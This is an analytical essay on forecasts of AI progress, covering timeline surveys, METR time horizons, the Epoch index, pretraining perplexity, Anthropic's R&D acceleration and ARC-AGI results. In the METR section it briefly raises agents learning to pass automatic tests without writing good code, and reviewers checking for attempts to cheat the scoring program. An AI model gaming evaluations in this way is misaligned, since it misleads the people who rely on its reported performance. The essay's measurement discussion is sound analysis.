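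AI Impacts also varies the form of its questions. It asks some people in which year the chance of reaching a milestone will be 50%, and others how likely the milestone is by a given year. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's three points and combines the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If someone gives a 10% chance in ten years, 30% in twenty and 60% in forty, the analyst has to infer their date for 50%, and a different choice of curve would change it. The headline date of 2042 therefore depends partly on the method of calculation.

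Members of the expert panel put more thought into their answers. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), while AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes. But the panel's questions can be hard to interpret. For some, members predict what share of the panel will eventually choose a given description of the world, and the institute at first reported these answers as plain probabilities. Predicting that 23% of members will describe progress as "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, and the institute corrected its wording after a complaint in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

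AI Impacts itself warns that researchers' predictions differ so widely that most individuals must be fairly inaccurate, though the group as a whole may do better. The surveys are good evidence that researchers disagree and that they now expect general AI sooner than they used to, but weak evidence that it will arrive in any particular year.

### Forecasts that have come due

We can't yet score forecasts for 2042, but researchers and forecasters have also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than AI Impacts' respondents did.

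| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

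These are respectable forecasts, although OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath by the time some respondents answered. Their big error was in forecasting revenue. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the year no better than those who expected it later, so accuracy about next year's test scores apparently doesn't indicate accuracy about the long run.

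Forecasters who expected slower AI progress did worse. In his October 2026 review, Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's guess. The actual score had reached 94% by September of that year.

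Forecasts of time horizons went out of date even faster. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median forecast was that the 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos's at 3.1 hours. The same experts gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings beyond Mythos.

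The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI appears to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Two months after that, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that finding a new idea would be much harder than solving a difficult problem with a known answer. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,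 did predict the breakthrough in July 2025, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, so these misses may exaggerate how wrong people were about AI in general. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They also predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than those in mathematics and programming.

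### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people, all in 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, the authors' medians were later, though 2027 was still the most likely single year. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over the next two decades would consider 2027 the most likely year but have a later median.

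In December 2025 the group moved its dates back. In its new model, AI automates programming in the 2030s and reaches superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo's own estimate was "around 2030", and he said progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace, so a year's worth of events took about 18 months. By July they had raised the figure to 75%.

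Forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The group had estimated that date by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an automated coder. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers, and they estimate how long that gain takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. After two doublings the gain would be 2, and engineers would work three times as fast. The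 change of method moved their dates only slightly.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

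They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. METR was also uncertain, and would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the overall speed-up was 1.3 times, the same calculation puts the speed-up from AI alone at only about 1.2 times.

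## Is AI improving faster or slower than before?

AI was improving faster in 2026 than in 2023 on the three measures researchers rely on most. METR's time horizon tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Only perplexity shows anything like a stall, which began in 2023 and ended abruptly in early 2026. Researchers disagree about how much progress has sped up and how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself.

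### METR's time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained computer tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts more than a hundred tasks, six times each, and a program checks the results.

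METR next fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In terms of odds, the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A task therefore had to be about eleven times shorter for the model's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, which makes β about 0.58.

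Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

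GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about five minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, puts o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Horizons then rose quickly.

| Model | METR's first estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
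| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos | May 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 |

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). From o3 to Mythos it rose almost ninefold in about a year, which is a doubling every four months or less. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. At that rate the horizon grows 11-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

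The newest figures are also the least certain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, a couple of lucky successes can move a model's result by hours. The Decoder reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and it now treats results above 16 hours as unreliable. But errors of this size wouldn't erase the trend. If the true horizon for Mythos were only eight hours, it would still be more than four times o3's, a larger rise than the old trend would have produced in a year.

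Some of the other objections concern the chart's level more than its slope. METR's contractors start each task unfamiliar with the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's. Someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task in forty minutes. Using those faster times would shorten every model's horizon, but if all the horizons shrank by a similar proportion, the doubling time would stay the same.

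Automatic scoring may be a more serious problem. In a separate study of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, according to the summary in its *Notes*. If that share stays constant, automatic scoring overstates how useful agents are but not how fast they improve. If agents are learning to pass tests faster than they are learning to write good code, the chart also exaggerates their rate of improvement. METR's reviewers do look for attempts to cheat the scoring program, but maintainers may still reject an honest solution that passes every test because the code is clumsy.

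METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which weakens Marcus's complaint about the 50% threshold. The LessWrong post reported that the two had diverged, and one suggested explanation was that noise had inflated the 50% figures. Much of that gap then closed with Mythos. Its 80% horizon was nearly seven times that of Opus 4.5, a larger rise than at the 50% threshold, so the recent acceleration also appears under the stricter standard.

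Neither threshold is a good measure of how AI performs on work that has to be right nearly every time. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number is unreliable because a small change in the curve would alter it enormously. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

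### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on a wider set of tests, but few benchmarks stay useful for long. The hard mathematics problems of 2026 would have been almost useless for measuring GPT-4, and current models get nearly everything right on many of the tests from GPT-4's day. The index links old and new tests through the models that took both. If an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C, their results on B show how far apart the two models are.

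Each model gets one number, its ability (C). Each benchmark gets two, its difficulty (D) and a slope (a) that describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index combines 37 benchmarks in this way. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

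Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests whether the index's twofold speed-up since April 2024 was a quirk by fitting seven kinds of curve, from a straight line to an exponential, to four measures of progress. On three of them, the trend became two to three times as steep when reasoning models appeared. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth.

Agreement among three of the four measures is good evidence, but the measures aren't fully independent. Most benchmarks tend to use questions whose answers a computer can check, and developers use the same kind of question for reinforcement learning. A change in training could therefore raise several measures at once while improving performance on other work much less. The scale also depends partly on the formula used to calculate it. As with IQ points, a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 140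 to 150, so "twice as fast" means only twice as many points a year.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's pretraining record

Perplexity avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. It applies the pretraining penalty to text that the model didn't see in training and takes the average. If the model gave the correct fragments probabilities of p₁ to p_N, then:

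average cross-entropy loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a passage has three fragments, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. A model that gave every fragment a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

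In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure, using held-out code from its own software. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss, or "log-perplexity", as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to start producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The difference between 0.91 and 0.76 applies to every fragment, so over a passage of 100 fragments, the better model gives the correct text a probability about three million times as high.

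Most of that improvement came in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

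This supports Sutskever's remark in 2024 that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, at least for OpenAI. The company tried a bigger model, GPT-4.5, but many people found it disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. Yet OpenAI's systems improved a great deal during the same period, with the time horizon rising from about five minutes for GPT-4 to six and a half hours for GPT-5.2.

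The improvement came mainly from post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that later reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Pachocki's suggestion that companies use perplexity to set limits on development. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

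| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is weaker overall. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

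In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress of this kind is possible. He compared newer and older open-weight models (which anyone can download) that had the same perplexity. Their index scores rose about half as fast (35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, AI would still advance about half as fast as it does now even if pretraining stopped improving altogether.

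The cause of the steep fall in early 2026 is less clear. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful design contributions to its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it finally fixed the problem, the gains from two years of research appeared at once in a model code-named Spud, with larger versions soon after.

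If gw is right, the sevenfold figure exaggerates the change, because the slow period was unusually slow and the fast one includes a backlog. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, which is about twice the rate of the flat period and under a third of the recent rate. Another year of data should help settle this, since the decline would slow if a backlog ran out but stay fast if research had lastingly improved.

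Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. He also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into fragments. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts a passage into 950 fragments instead of 1,000, each fragment contains more to predict, so an equally good model's loss per fragment rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. Such a switch could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

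The choice of text could also distort the record, since a model trained on more code like OpenAI's would do better on this test without being much better at anything else. Microsoft presumably didn't train its MAI-2 model to imitate OpenAI's programmers, yet the model had a loss of 0.819 on the same text with the same tokenizer, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that training on similar code explains all of the improvement.

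Perplexity will also become harder to interpret as models improve. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI expects the loss curve to flatten as models approach that limit, even though each small reduction in loss may then bring a larger improvement in ability. A flatter curve therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that progress had stalled.

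### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these measures describe models that companies have released, but METR has also studied one company from the inside. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient training had become. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It didn't pay METR but gave it free use of AI models for the work.

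METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to account for uncertainty that the interval leaves out.

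The unreleased models matter a good deal to this result. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The internal models make that hard to believe, but a leap followed by a faster pace is still plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well.

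METR's estimate of 1.9 also depends on its method and on which developers it includes. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. That drop may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR adds that its comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. The 1.9 figure is therefore best treated as an estimate for one company on one kind of task.

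METR stresses that its 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration is an uncertain guess. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

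Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A programmer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa had already looked at a firmer number, the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times what it had been before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he estimated from this that coding agents made individual researchers a little more than twice as productive.

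Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but defended the decision. METR was free to say that Anthropic had removed material and which findings depended on it. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not have settled the debate.

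There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. Its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. METR also didn't simply accept Anthropic's account of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

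### Evidence for a smaller speed-up

Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. The difference from Anthropic may arise because Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research, or because Google DeepMind has other constraints that faster coding doesn't relieve. Google DeepMind was also reporting on itself, whereas outsiders examined Anthropic's data.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration. A company that hires more researchers and runs more experiments should make faster progress even if AI contributes nothing, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is improving AI. METR's finding on training compute rules out only one version of this explanation, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. They also spend heavily on running AI agents, which economists could count either as an ordinary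 input or as AI speeding up its own development.

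## Are today's AI systems still narrow?

Time horizons and index scores measure how fast AI is improving, but mainly on software and on questions with known answers. A system could improve on both measures and still be useless for anything else, as AlphaZero was outside its board games. The leading models are no longer that narrow, but it is harder to judge how general they are, because a model that can help prove a famous theorem may still fail to detect that the web page it has just written is dull.

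### One model, many jobs

Until a few years ago, researchers built a new system for each problem. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) finds that machine-learning tools from the 1990s onward needed extensive training for one problem and rarely worked on others. A company that wanted to recognise faces, translate letters and forecast sales needed three systems and often three teams.

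People now use a single model for many kinds of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several unrelated jobs. He asked it to turn a tiny programmable keyboard into a games console, although he knew of no public instructions for this. It read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games from a single prompt. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, says he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in this work at the end of a semester.

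He chose the tasks and judged them himself, so this is an expert's impression and not a measurement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a larger comparison, OpenAI's GDPval. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. They rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the tasks. The graders often disagreed, and OpenAI was testing its own models among others. But a narrow system could not have attempted such a wide range of tasks.

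### What is still specialised

Most AI systems in use are probably still narrow. Spam filters, card-fraud checks and video recommenders each do one job. Biologists use AlphaFold, rather than a chatbot, to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Driverless taxis run on systems trained for driving, and many factory robots repeat programmed movements.

Specialised systems remain in use for good reasons. A self-driving car has to react in a fraction of a second, and a factory that welds the same door all day gains little from a robot that can hold a conversation. General models can also use specialised ones as tools, as biologists do, so the continued use of AlphaFold is weak evidence that AI is still narrow.

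Household robots are a better test, since a home requires many different skills. Margondai and colleagues cite a Stanford AI Index figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. General models have started to compete in robotics. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can make robots solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The model may do much worse in a real kitchen, where a robot has to handle wet glasses and work around pets.

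### Exams and office work

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, from mathematics to the humanities. Jedlička reports that leading models often scored below 10% in early 2025 and that some had passed 40% by June 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave Fable 5.2's score with tools as 74.2%. Few people, if any, could do as well across so many subjects. But the exam tests breadth of knowledge more than breadth of skill, and every question has a definite answer.

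The same models do worse when they have to operate a computer. According to the software company Vellum, Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 65.0% on the exam with tools but 41.7% on the strict version of OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use. The OSWorld score may be slightly too low, because the model scored zero whenever its safeguards intervened.

Hendrycks and colleagues' ability-by-ability score would measure breadth better than either test, but their 57% for GPT-5 dates from 2025, before any of these results, and is too old to describe current models.

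### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes all three versions. In each ARC-AGI-1 task, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids showing the same change before and after, and has to make that change to a new grid. For example, the largest shape in every pair might turn red. People take about 30 seconds per task.

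ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules. For example, a shape's colour might determine which way it moves, and its size might determine how far. People take about five minutes on average, and Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of recorded human attempts succeeded. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks, by which it means that at least some people have solved each one.

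ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small computer games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by pressing keys and watching what happens, over at least six levels that build on one another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%.

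People had solved all 135 games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.37%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by late July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the next jump, in September, and Faisal (2026) gives the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own settings | Source |
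|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | No figure | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No figure | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No figure | Faisal |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's settings also preserve its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings if a company offers them to all its customers and didn't develop them for the test. The near-perfect scores count under that rule. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so its scores didn't come from blind trial and error.

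A high score is less impressive when the system was built for the test. In this year's ARC Prize contest, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as Opus 5. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of GPT-3, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small is almost certainly narrow, yet its score was higher than last year's winning score on the private test, 24.03%, though the two sets of puzzles may differ in difficulty.

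General models may also have trained on this kind of puzzle. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the training data must have included plenty of ARC material. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning.

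### The mathematics of autumn 2026

This autumn, AI solved problems whose answers could not have been in its training data, because nobody had solved them before. In September, OpenAI produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, for a fluid with an outside force acting on it. In October, it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is about as hard as finding the best answer. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

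The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, and Faisal credits it to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. According to Todd, AI had by then also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. Fable 5.2 has since solved two in theoretical physics.

AlphaZero was superhuman too, so excelling in one field doesn't make a system general. But unlike AlphaZero, Claude is a general model that other people use for spreadsheets and letters. The results are also evidence against the idea that language models can only recombine what they have read, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include most of what mathematicians do.

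AI has had less success with elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank measures how rich it is in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and whether ranks have a limit is still unknown. Unique Games shows that AI can have new ideas, but it evidently doesn't have them for every problem.

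### Why is ability so uneven?

GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and then scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says this puzzled the company's staff. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, in which the player has to turn a bucket and pour paint from it to copy a picture.

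The foundation had already read the reasoning that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced while playing that game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that by its fourth move the model had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth the key that poured the paint, but it never combined the two facts. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on a ball and paddle that weren't there.

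The test's set-up caused some of this poor performance. The official version discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. With OpenAI's settings, which preserved that reasoning, the model solved all six levels of the paint game.

The failures Mollick found in Fable 5.2 are subtler, and better memory might not fix them. He asked it to recreate a famously brutal literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. A research paper it wrote on company registration fees grew to 182 pages, because it responded to each criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. It could fix such problems in minutes when Mollick pointed them out, but it didn't find them on its own.

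The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as it can with a proof but not with a joke. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that reasoning models can automate a field when the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, companies will automate one field after another as they pay for the data and the checking programs, and abilities that can't be checked this way will lag behind.

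This fits the overall pattern, in which AI systems are far better at mathematics and code than at tasks that require taste. It doesn't show how much training in fields where answers can be checked helps a model in other fields.

The best evidence that skills spread poorly comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, and the model's score on that test rose sharply. On Witness, The Decoder reports, it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move when a puzzle used common game mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on one genre of puzzle would produce this pattern, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. The same explanation fits Wiblin's account of 2025, when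 models' skill in algebra did little to help them book flights.

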